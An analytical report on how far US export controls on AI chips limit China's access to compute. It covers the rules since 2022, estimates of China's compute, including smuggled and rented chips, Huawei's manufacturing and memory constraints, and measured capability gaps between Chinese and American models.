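# How far control of AI chips limits who can build or misuse frontier AI, compared with decisions about its use

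## What do controls on AI chips restrict, and what would count as success?

Controls on AI chips are legal limits on who may buy, and more recently who may rent, the specialised processors behind the most capable artificial intelligence systems. The United States introduced them in October 2022, with China as the main target. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses sensitive exports, has revised them several times since. Supporters hope the controls will reduce the number of states and companies able to build the most advanced AI, and the number of people able to do harm with it. Chips are only part of what is needed to build or misuse AI. A company that already owns a hundred thousand of them still chooses what to train and whom to serve, and an army with a capable model still chooses whether to use it to pick targets. Judging the controls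 therefore requires comparing their effects with those of such choices.

### Compute and its units

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips, wired together by the thousand in data centres. Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference chip. Amazon's cloud business announced a machine with 20,000 H100s. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, put the machine's power draw at more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling and networking.

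Training is the computation that produces a model. The software makes predictions over a vast body of text or images, and after each batch it adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to slightly improve its next predictions. The trained weights are stored in files, and anyone with those files and enough hardware can run the model. OpenAI keeps the weights of GPT-4 on servers it controls, so customers can only send the model requests. By contrast, Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* classes Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot launched in July 2026, as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights.

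Inference means running a finished model, which happens every time a chatbot replies. Running one copy of a large model takes far less hardware than training it, perhaps a few dozen chips by Sastry and colleagues' estimate. But inference for millions of users adds up, and Amazon's cloud business once put it at 90 per cent of its workload. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached at the time. GPT-4 was one in early 2024 but has long since been surpassed.

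Engineers measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. In October 2023 President Biden ordered American developers to report any run above 10^26 FLOP, a size that no publicly known model had then reached (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025). An H100 chip performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision usual in training, so 20,000 of them would take about 58 days to perform 10^26. Real runs fall well short of peak speed, and at 40 per cent of it the same job would take nearly five months.

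Because data centres hold a mixture of chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e) by comparing peak speeds. Nvidia's H20, which the company designed for the Chinese market, reaches about 15 per cent of the H100's peak speed, so 100,000 H20s count as roughly 15,000 H100e. The conversion is crude because it ignores memory speed, which often limits the speed of inference (running a finished model). The H20 has faster memory than the H100, so it is more useful for inference than its H100e figure suggests.

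### Why chips became the target

The case for controlling chips starts from how closely AI capability has followed compute. In the founding paper for that case, Sastry and colleagues cite data from the research group Epoch showing that the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months after 2010 and grew 350 million-fold in thirteen years. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled only about every two years, and developers made up most of the difference by spending more and connecting more chips. They did so because each tenfold increase in training compute cuts a model's prediction error by about the same percentage, a relationship known as a power law. On this reasoning, an actor without access to large clusters of chips stays several steps behind. However, better algorithms can lower the error achieved with a given amount of compute, and a lower prediction error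 does not translate neatly into skill at any particular task.

AI development also depends on data, algorithms and skilled people, but Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is concentrated. A large cluster is detectable because it fills a building the size of several football fields and draws as much power as a town. Compute is excludable because its owner can disconnect a customer, and a chip running one job cannot run another at the same time. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm for free, and the American government failed when it tried to hold back the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Officials can also count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections, but talent has no comparable unit.

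Export controls rely most on the concentration of the supply chain. According to figures collected by Sastry and colleagues, Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90 per cent of contract production of the most advanced chips in 2020. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and are all made by one Dutch company, ASML. The large-scale producers of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory mounted beside the processor, are SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A government with leverage over a few firms can therefore affect supply almost everywhere. The United States has extended its leverage through foreign direct product rules, under which a chip made abroad with American technology still needs an American licence.

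Sastry and colleagues cite the American controls as an existing example of compute policy but explicitly decline to call them wise or effective. They are at least as interested in reporting duties, chip registries and joint projects. They also list many weaknesses of compute policy: algorithms improve, narrow models can be dangerous with little compute, and buyers have strong incentives to smuggle chips, evade the rules or build their own supply chain.

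Their argument about misuse is indirect. They concede that controlling compute works poorly against small deployments, especially when weights are freely available, because one copy of a model runs on so few machines that nobody can reliably find it. They conclude that governments should act earlier, during training, when the hardware is easy to spot. If nobody trains a dangerous model without supervision, there will be no uncontrolled copies to find. The conclusion holds only if every developer who gets the chips also keeps the weights secure, because a single release or theft makes the model available to people who could never have trained it.

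### The American rules since 2022

Export controls require the seller of a listed chip to get a licence from BIS before shipping it to certain countries or customers. BIS sets a review policy for each kind of application. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve, while under case-by-case review they weigh each application. Moving from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review can reopen a market even though the chip stays on the list.

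BIS released its first rule on AI chips on 7 October 2022, according to its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The rule covered chips that combined high processing speed with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower connections and similar processing speed. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, BIS closed that gap a year later by replacing the connection-speed test with one based on performance density, which is roughly processing power per unit of chip area. It also widened the licence requirement to 43 countries to deter shipment through third parties, the same article reports. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory.

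The most ambitious version of these controls, the AI Diffusion Rule, never went into operation. The outgoing Biden administration published it in January 2025. It required licences worldwide, sorted countries into tiers, set chip allocations for many of them, and controlled the weights of advanced models. Compliance was due on 15 May 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, but that month the Trump administration told its enforcement officers to ignore the rule.

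| Date | Measure | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | First rule on AI chips | Licences for the most capable AI chips, and for advanced chipmaking equipment, going to China | BIS |
| 17 October 2023 | Revised thresholds | More chips and more countries covered | Mondaq |
| December 2024 | Memory rule | High-bandwidth memory covered | BIS |
| 13 January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Worldwide licensing, country allocations, a control on model weights | Mondaq |
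| April 2025 | H20 restriction | Licence requirement halts sales of the H20 to China | Nvidia's disclosure that month |
| May 2025 | Diffusion Rule abandoned | BIS announces that it will not enforce the rule | Mondaq |
| July 2025 | H20 reversal | Government promises licences for the H20 | Nvidia's announcement that month |
| 8 December 2025 | H200 permission | President Trump says that he will allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers | His statement that day |
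| 15 January 2026 | H200 rule | Case-by-case review replaces the presumption of denial for the H200 and similar or weaker chips | BIS |
| 19 November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Licences for chips in data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, and for chips going to five transit countries | Law firms' summaries |

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) sets conditions on chip exports. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay any American order. Shipments of a given chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen anyone who will use them remotely.

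The newest rule covers renting chips. For years, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could, in most cases, lawfully rent one in Malaysia. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity fell outside the export regulations, and notes that BIS had pressed Congress for a law to cover it. Data-centre operators may be able to cite that history in court. For now, the rule requires a licence when a supplier knows that chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS singled out Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil for their risk of diversion. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also reports a separate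 licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates.

This rule took effect on publication on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Singh gave the same date, but ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) incorrectly reported that the rule took effect immediately. BIS had filed the text on 16 November. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days from publication, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence, so nobody can yet observe the rule's full effect in early December 2026. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026), dated 2 December, describes the same rule and no later one.

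The rental threshold is a real obstacle to training a frontier model but would hardly hinder a small group that already has a model to run. BIS set it at 12 million units of total processing performance, a score that multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* reports a calculation that this equals about 750 H100s. At peak speed, 750 H100s would need more than four years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. If one copy of a large model takes a few dozen chips, the same 750 could run around twenty copies at once. The November rule also deleted the control on model weights, which BIS had never enforced.

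### What would count as success

The government's statements set more than one standard for success. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gave the aim as denying China technology it could use to modernise its armed forces. By January 2026 the stated aim was to preserve American technological superiority, and BIS wrote that its conditions should keep the destination country's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. This later standard is relative, so a control can meet it and still fail the earlier one. If a Chinese company trains a strong model a year after its American rivals, the United States has kept its lead, but the Chinese military may have had all the compute it needed throughout.

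Building a frontier model and misusing one are separate outcomes, and each requires the material means, an organisation able to use them, and a decision to do so.

For building a frontier model, the means are tens of thousands of advanced chips, together with electricity, data and money. The organisation is the staff who can keep a cluster of that size working and find better methods. Sastry and colleagues mention that the researchers who invented the Transformer, the design underlying today's language models, had about as much data and compute as earlier researchers but contributed a new idea. Someone in charge also has to commit the budget to a frontier model rather than something else.

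Misusing a frontier model takes much less hardware than building one. The means are access to a capable model, either through an account with its provider or through a copy of the weights and a modest number of chips. The organisation is the people and equipment needed to turn the model's output into harm. A pathogen design, for example, injures nobody until someone with a laboratory and the necessary skill makes the pathogen. The decision belongs to two parties. An attacker has to want the harm, and whoever controls the model has to have released it or failed to refuse the request. Employees can also lead a company to refuse work it is capable of doing, as when Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract, after its staff protested.

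Each of the three is necessary, so lacking any one prevents the outcome, which makes it hard to tell which one was responsible. Most countries have no frontier model, and for most of them American licensing has little to do with it, because they lack the engineers or the money, or have never tried. Claiming that denial of chips stopped a particular actor calls for several kinds of evidence.

- The actor was trying and was otherwise able. It had placed orders for chips, hired the staff, set aside the money and preferably trained good smaller models already.
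- The shortage came from the control. This is less obvious than it sounds, because in early 2024 even companies with budgets in the billions waited months or years for large orders, with no government in their way.
- Substitutes fell short. Chips made at home, rented, smuggled or bought before the deadline all count as means, and so do methods that get the same result from less compute. How many chips reach China by these routes is a matter of measurement.
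- Results moved with supply, so that models came later or weaker after a tightening and recovered after a loosening.

The last kind would be the most persuasive, and US policy reversals have come close to providing an experiment. The government stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, promised in July to allow them again, and allowed sales of the H200 from January 2026. The results are hard to interpret, because Chinese firms stocked up on chipmaking equipment ahead of expected controls, according to reports cited by Sastry and colleagues, and a model released in one quarter reflects purchases made long before. Comparing Chinese laboratories with similar skill but unequal access to chips would avoid part of the problem.

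A control can partly succeed even if the model is still built, by delaying it a year, doubling its cost, or leaving its owner able to serve only a tenth as many users. Any strengthening of the target's own chip industry that results from the control counts against that success. Some analysts cited by Sastry and colleagues took Huawei's 7-nanometre phone chip of 2023 as a sign that the controls were speeding up Chinese self-sufficiency; others replied that China had been pursuing self-sufficiency long before October 2022. If the first group is right, a restriction could reduce the supply of chips for five years and increase it afterwards.

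The clearest evidence that chip controls prevent misuse would be a case where someone with the intent and skill to do harm could not get access to a model because he could not get the hardware. Chip controls do not obstruct an attacker who uses an ordinary chatbot account. If the provider detects him and closes the account, that success comes from a decision about use.

Companies affected by chip controls have a stake in how those controls are judged, so their claims need some discounting. When the worldwide rule appeared, Nvidia said it would "do nothing to enhance US security", as Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported, but Nvidia was also the company with the most sales to lose. A Chinese developer who blames the chip ban for a late model may be right, but the ban is also a convenient excuse. Purchase records, disclosed training compute and release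 dates are better evidence than what companies tell reporters.

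## How much computing power do the controls keep from China?

Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's leading AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone owned about 25 per cent. The controls explain only part of that gap, because Chinese AI firms also have less to spend. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that the six leading Chinese firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. The 5 per cent excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which together may exceed what they own.

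### China's compute by source

In early 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk tried to count all the AI chips that Chinese companies could use, however they got access to them. Its *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total at 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a 90 per cent confidence range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a further estimate for smuggled chips.

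| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100e) | Range | Method | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign makers since 2020 | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Sellers' disclosures and sales data | ChinaTalk |
| Chips from Chinese makers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Company reports and sales data | ChinaTalk |
| Smuggled chips, 2024–25 | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million | Simulation from reported cases | ChinaTalk |
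| Smuggled chips, 2024–25 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Simulation from alleged cases and the grey market | Epoch AI |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Simulation from known data centres, plus an allowance for unknown ones | ChinaTalk |

The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable, because the sellers are public companies whose filings give a good idea of their Chinese sales. Chinese customers bought roughly 198,000 of Nvidia's A100s before the first rule of October 2022. Over the next year they bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s, versions for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. They then bought nearly 1.5 million H20s. These count as only 224,000 H100e, but ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 for inference, so the table probably understates how many users Chinese companies can serve.

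Huawei's Ascend chips account for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e from Chinese makers. Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and several smaller designers account for the rest. These numbers are based on the makers' own specifications, and nobody outside China has established how closely the chips match those specifications in practice.

Rented compute is the largest and least certain item in Aqib Zakaria's estimate. He started with ranges for data centres in Southeast Asia that serve Chinese companies. The biggest unknown there was a ByteDance project with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. He added ranges for American, European and other Asian sites from tender documents and press reports, then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered compute. He asked all four large American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would tell him.

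Zakaria also argues that network delays make these chips unsuitable for large training runs. This seems wrong, because training needs fast connections between the chips inside a data centre, but the engineers running it can work from another continent. A reader made a similar objection in a comment on the article and suggested that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle. In November 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell cited press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

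If the estimate is even roughly right, Chinese companies were getting over a third of their compute by a route that American rules mostly left open until the remote-access rule of November 2026. Strict enforcement of that rule could therefore deprive them of more compute than ending smuggling completely would. One test will be a Malaysian data centre due to open in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's most advanced servers. The expected customer is a large Chinese technology company, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*, which draws on reporting by the *New York Times*.

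Zakaria's total can be roughly checked against two other figures. Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, estimated the compute that Chinese companies would need to train and serve their models, and also got about 2.8 million H100e. A comment under Zakaria's article cites a Chinese official's speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOPS at the end of 2025. That is about 0.8 million H100e if the official meant 8-bit arithmetic, or 1.6 million if he meant the 16-bit arithmetic usual in training, compared with the 1.8 million that Zakaria estimates are located in China. Zakaria claims to be right only within an order of magnitude, and a news story about one smuggling case raised his median smuggling estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

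### Owned, located or rented

Published estimates of China's share of world compute range from 5 to about 14 per cent, mostly because they measure different things. If an American cloud company keeps one of its chips in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese developer, the chip counts as American in ownership data, Malaysian in customs data and Chinese in ChinaTalk's count.

The 5 per cent covers only chips that mainland customers own and that Nvidia, AMD or Huawei made. In ChinaTalk's count, the same makers' chips, without the smuggled ones, come to 1.16 million H100e, or 5.8 per cent of a world stock of 20 million. Zakaria took much of his sales data from Epoch, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks. Smaller Chinese designers add one percentage point and smuggled chips add about three, by Epoch AI's median estimate, so roughly 10 per cent of the world's AI compute was in China at the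 end of 2025. In October 2026 Epoch AI used customs records to reach a similar estimate, that about 10 per cent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in China, including the chips China makes itself, and 72 per cent in the United States. Adding rented chips brings China's total to ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million H100e, or 14 per cent of the world stock.

Who can train a frontier model depends more on who uses the chips than on who owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that its data track owners rather than users. None of these sources breaks the Chinese total down by laboratory, so each company could be short of compute even if the national total is large. Still, the order of magnitude is fairly clear. ChinaTalk's upper bound for all of China, 4.8 million H100e, is slightly below the 5 million that Epoch AI attributes to Google.

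### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimated smuggling in two ways. First, its researchers listed the public allegations from 2024 and 2025 that chips had been diverted from lawful supply chains to China, typically through intermediary companies. These allegations cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The researchers lowered that figure to account for false allegations and chips that never arrived, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Second, they multiplied the number of grey-market sellers in China by the number of chips each might handle in a year. The first method gave a median of 530,000 H100e and the second 700,000. Combining them gave the median of 660,000.

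Both methods depend heavily on a guess. For the export method, the researchers had to guess what share of smuggling comes to light. They put it at around 25 per cent, but possibly as low as 10 or as high as 80, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. For the market method, they had to guess how many chips each seller handles a year, which could be 200 or 12,000. Two cases also make up almost nine-tenths of the alleged total, and both were unproven when the report appeared in April 2026. In the larger one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a company that passed most of them on to China, but they specify only $510 million worth that arrived.

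Trade statistics provide a check on smuggling estimates that doesn't rely on journalists or prosecutors. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the prices in its list of cases, that would be between 130,000 and 170,000 H100e. Two countries' trade figures can disagree for innocent reasons, so this is supporting evidence at best, but it makes it seem fairly likely that smuggling reached at least the low end of the estimates.

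Smuggling also seems to increase when legal sales are blocked. The *Financial Times* reported that over $1 billion of restricted chips entered China between April and July 2025, while Washington was blocking the H20. Epoch AI converts that to about 44,000 H100e. Legal H20 sales had supplied roughly the same amount of computing power in an average quarter. Nobody knows how much of the smuggling would have happened anyway, but banning a legal chip probably reduces China's supply by less than the sales it stops.

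### Megaspeed and enforcement

The second of the two large cases concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company founded in 2023. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, it has imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at its sites. If the other 50,000 all went to China, they would amount to about 111,000 H100e. Their diversion to China is an allegation, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none went there.

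The official record contains less evidence. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice On Megaspeed* (2026) says that Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. Its investigators asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal part of the investigation. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* points out that, as of mid-November 2026, the authorities had disclosed no charges and nobody had established that chips were diverted.

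In early December members of Congress questioned Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, for 11 hours. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that Huang acknowledged some Nvidia chips had ended up in China but said the company had not known. His admission confirms that chips are diverted, which few people doubted, but does not prove that Megaspeed was responsible.

Even without a verdict, the case shows how long enforcement can take. At least four months passed between the opening of the investigation and the request for Nvidia's records, and at least five before the inspection. The investigators may have had good reasons for that pace, but enough chips for a large data centre could have moved in the meantime. BIS also depends on sellers to know their customers. After interviewing Huang and Nvidia's top lawyer, Representative Gregory Meeks said that Nvidia "had no real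 person in charge" of export compliance, according to The Standard's *Nvidia lawyer says alleged Chinese spy sought job, contradicts CEO* (2026). But according to Huang's prepared testimony for the Senate, the company has a team for this purpose. Still, the government says it has charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, as Hindustan Times notes, and Epoch AI thinks the recent disruption of several large operations may already have reduced the flow of smuggled chips.

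### Licences granted and chips delivered

Licence records released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 19 November 2026 are the best evidence of what China would buy if it could. They cover Nvidia's H200 and AMD's equivalent, the MI325X. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies sought permission to ship 3.4 million of these chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved about 879,000, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). A blog article, Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026), gives the exact number as 879,868, across 21 applications as of 11 May. Tencent was to get 150,000, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000. The Pentagon lists all four as Chinese military companies.

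Probably very few of the approved chips reached China, though the exact number is unclear. None had arrived by May, according to Outlook India (2026), and in July the Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. Exporters often leave licences partly unused, as BIS stressed when Congress published an earlier set of records (The Straits Times, *US approved 192 licences for exports to blacklisted Chinese firms*, 2023). Adding all 879,868 chips to China's stock would therefore include chips that were approved but may not have been delivered.

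The H200 performs arithmetic at about the same speed as the H100, so the request amounted to at least 3.4 million H100e. In six months, companies asked to send China more compute than ChinaTalk thinks it had from all sources. Some buyers probably inflated their orders because they expected to receive only a fraction of them. But even if only half the demand was real, the shortfall was about 1.7 million H100e, nearly as much compute as all the AI chips then in China provided. This is the strongest indication that Chinese companies have much less compute than they want and could pay for.

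The share of the shortfall caused by American policy is harder to estimate. Washington did not approve about 2.5 million of the chips in that period. Most of the chips it did approve also failed to arrive, and both the strict licence conditions and China's own import restrictions may have contributed. Epoch AI notes that China restricted imports of the H20 after the United States agreed in July 2025 to allow its sale again. If the Chinese government is keeping out foreign chips to build up its own industry, it is choosing part of the shortage, and that part would continue even if the American controls ended.

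The records also raise doubts about the screening of buyers. Nvidia's applications named two companies that the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, calls fronts for smuggling, and *New York Times* reporters found empty offices at both addresses, according to Freedom Bunker. Mast's accusation remains unproven, but even if he is wrong, a legal channel of this size needs officials who can identify fake buyers.

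### What limits Huawei

With Nvidia's legal sales paused, Huawei became China's largest source of AI compute in 2025. Epoch AI's forecast, updated in September 2026, has Huawei making 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia making 5.9 million chips. The gap in computing power is much wider. Huawei's chips would provide the equivalent of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. That share rises to 6 per cent if Huawei's total is at the top of its confidence interval and Nvidia's is at the bottom.

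Manufacturing is one limit on China's computing power. An AI chip contains one or more dies, pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and its speed depends largely on how many transistors fit on them. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre with its best process in mass production, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia's next chips will use. The export controls prevent SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, so it prints each fine layer in several passes with older ones, which is slower and more expensive. Epoch AI expects TSMC's roughly twofold advantage in density to last until at least 2030.

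Huawei could compensate with bigger dies, but a bigger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the share of working dies shrinks exponentially with area. For example, if half of all 665-square-millimetre dies work, about two-thirds of 400-square-millimetre dies would. The larger size is roughly that of the dies in Huawei's 910C from 2025, and the smaller is roughly that of the dies in its new Ascend 950. Huawei probably chose the smaller size to improve yields.

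High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tighter limit for now. The processor reads the model's weights from this memory repeatedly while generating text, so slow memory leaves the processor idle. In 2026, China's main producer, CXMT, was only beginning to make HBM in quantity. Of the 1.5 million Ascend chips in the forecast, about 240,000 contain Chinese HBM and 750,000 use a slower kind of memory. The remaining 510,000 depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

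Epoch AI tested that forecast against assumptions generous to Huawei. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as its domestic suppliers could provide, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would still be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. If Chinese memory production grew eighteenfold from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia in 2028. Huawei would do a little better in inference, where memory speed often matters more than arithmetic. Measured by total memory bandwidth, its output using only Chinese HBM would reach 3.2 per cent of Nvidia's in 2028.

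Real performance could be higher or lower than these figures. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, and DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Ascend chips even after Huawei sent engineers to help. Huawei is stronger at connecting chips. It already sells a system that links 384 of them and plans one with 8,192, although signals between distant chips in the larger system would have to cross shared links that may be congested. The shortage of Nvidia chips also gives Chinese laboratories a reason to work around Ascend's faults and report them to Huawei, so the ban on chip sales may be helping Huawei improve its alternative.

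The controls on lithography machines and memory therefore appear to limit China's domestic chip supply more than the ban on finished chips does. That ban would achieve much less if SMIC could buy the machines that TSMC uses.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is an example of what the company can build. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) tracks the site through satellite images, in which moving fans and water vapour above the cooling towers indicate which buildings are running. Workers began clearing land in October 2023. The first building was operating by June 2025 with an estimated 19,000 H100 equivalents, and by August 2026 the site had 81,000, at a cost of $6.4 billion. Epoch projects 141,000 for early 2028. It inferred the number of chips from cooling capacity, company statements and a reported rack occupancy of 76 per cent, so the estimates could be well off for any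 one building.

Horinger has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, by Epoch AI's estimate. Huawei's entire forecast output for 2026 would provide about three-quarters of Colossus 2's capacity. Horinger has less capacity than the 111,000 H100e at stake in the Megaspeed allegation, so a single smuggling operation on that scale would matter as much to China's supply as its flagship project. Horinger could still complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks if its chips could work together at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

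### Chip stockpiles

Export controls do not affect chips that are already in China. Chinese customers can still legally use the A100s, A800s, H800s and H20s they bought before each ban, which add up to about 440,000 H100e. Each restriction followed a period of legal sales, so buyers had time to hoard chips as well as make ordinary purchases, but sales data cannot separate the two.

Huawei also accumulated parts. A teardown cited by Epoch AI found that the processor dies in Huawei's 910C came from TSMC and the memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips* reports a December 2025 letter in which Representative John Moolenaar wrote that Huawei had illegally procured the chip from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers through shell companies. He predicted that Huawei's next chip would be worse once the company had to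 rely on Chinese factories. He seems to have been right about arithmetic speed. ChinaTalk's conversion puts the 910C at about three-quarters of an H100's speed, while the Ascend 950 reaches about half.

Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks of high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 controls took effect, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. This delayed the effect of the memory controls by well over a year. Epoch AI expects Huawei to exhaust the supply in 2026. After that, production depends on how much memory CXMT can make and how much smugglers can bring in.

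Finished chips last longer, but they become a smaller part of the world's compute as everyone else keeps buying. A country with 1 million of the world's 20 million H100e has a 5 per cent share, close to China's position at the end of 2025. If the world's stock triples each year while the country adds nothing, its share falls to 1.7 per cent after one year (1 million of 60 million) and 0.6 per cent after two (1 million of 180 million).

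The world's stock may grow somewhat more slowly than threefold a year. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and if sales kept growing at that pace, the total stock would eventually grow at the same rate. At 2.5-fold growth, the share would be 2 per cent after one year and 0.8 per cent after two. Nvidia's forecast output for 2026 would by itself more than double the world's stock. The conclusion hardly depends on the exact rate, and the calculation leaves out chips that break down, which would make the share fall faster.

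The stockpile's absolute computing power does not decline in the same way. If its owner could connect 1 million H100e and run them at 40 per cent of peak, they would complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about three days, whether this year or in two years. Algorithmic progress also reduces the compute needed for a given capability, so the same chips can train a better model each year.

Suppose a developer starts level with the leader and then buys no more chips, while the leader triples its chips every year. Suppose also that better methods double what each chip achieves every year (a rate chosen for easy arithmetic) and that both sides learn them at the same time. After two years, the developer's effective compute has grown fourfold. The leader's has grown 36-fold, and it passed the fourfold mark after about nine months. The developer is therefore about 15 months behind the leader in the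 models it can train.

In general, the lag after t years is t × ln g / (ln g + ln a), where g is the yearly growth in the leader's chips and a is the yearly gain from better methods. With these numbers, the lag grows by a little over seven months a year. A stockpile therefore cannot keep its owner at the frontier, but the owner can still reach each level the leader has reached, after a longer delay each time. A lag of 15 months may ruin a company competing for customers, while an army that wants a particular capability may only have to wait for it.

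## Has less computing power meant weaker models?

Chinese developers have far less computing power than their American rivals, but published estimates put their best models only about three to eight months behind the American leaders in 2026. A shortage of chips could cause a lag of that size, but so could several other factors. Some Chinese laboratories also appear to have used chips that the United States does not allow into China.

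### Measured gaps

To measure a capability lag, evaluators give Chinese and American models the same tasks and look for the older American model that did about as well as the new Chinese one. The lag is the time between the release of those two models.

The most detailed public estimate comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026. The model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

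CAISI combined the test results using a method from educational testing. Each model has a capability level θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). CAISI estimated the levels that best fit all the results and put them on a scale where 400 more points mean ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

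| Field | Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% (estimated) | 71% |
| Software | PortBench | 44% | 78% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 81% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 46% | 79% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74% | 79% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 96% |
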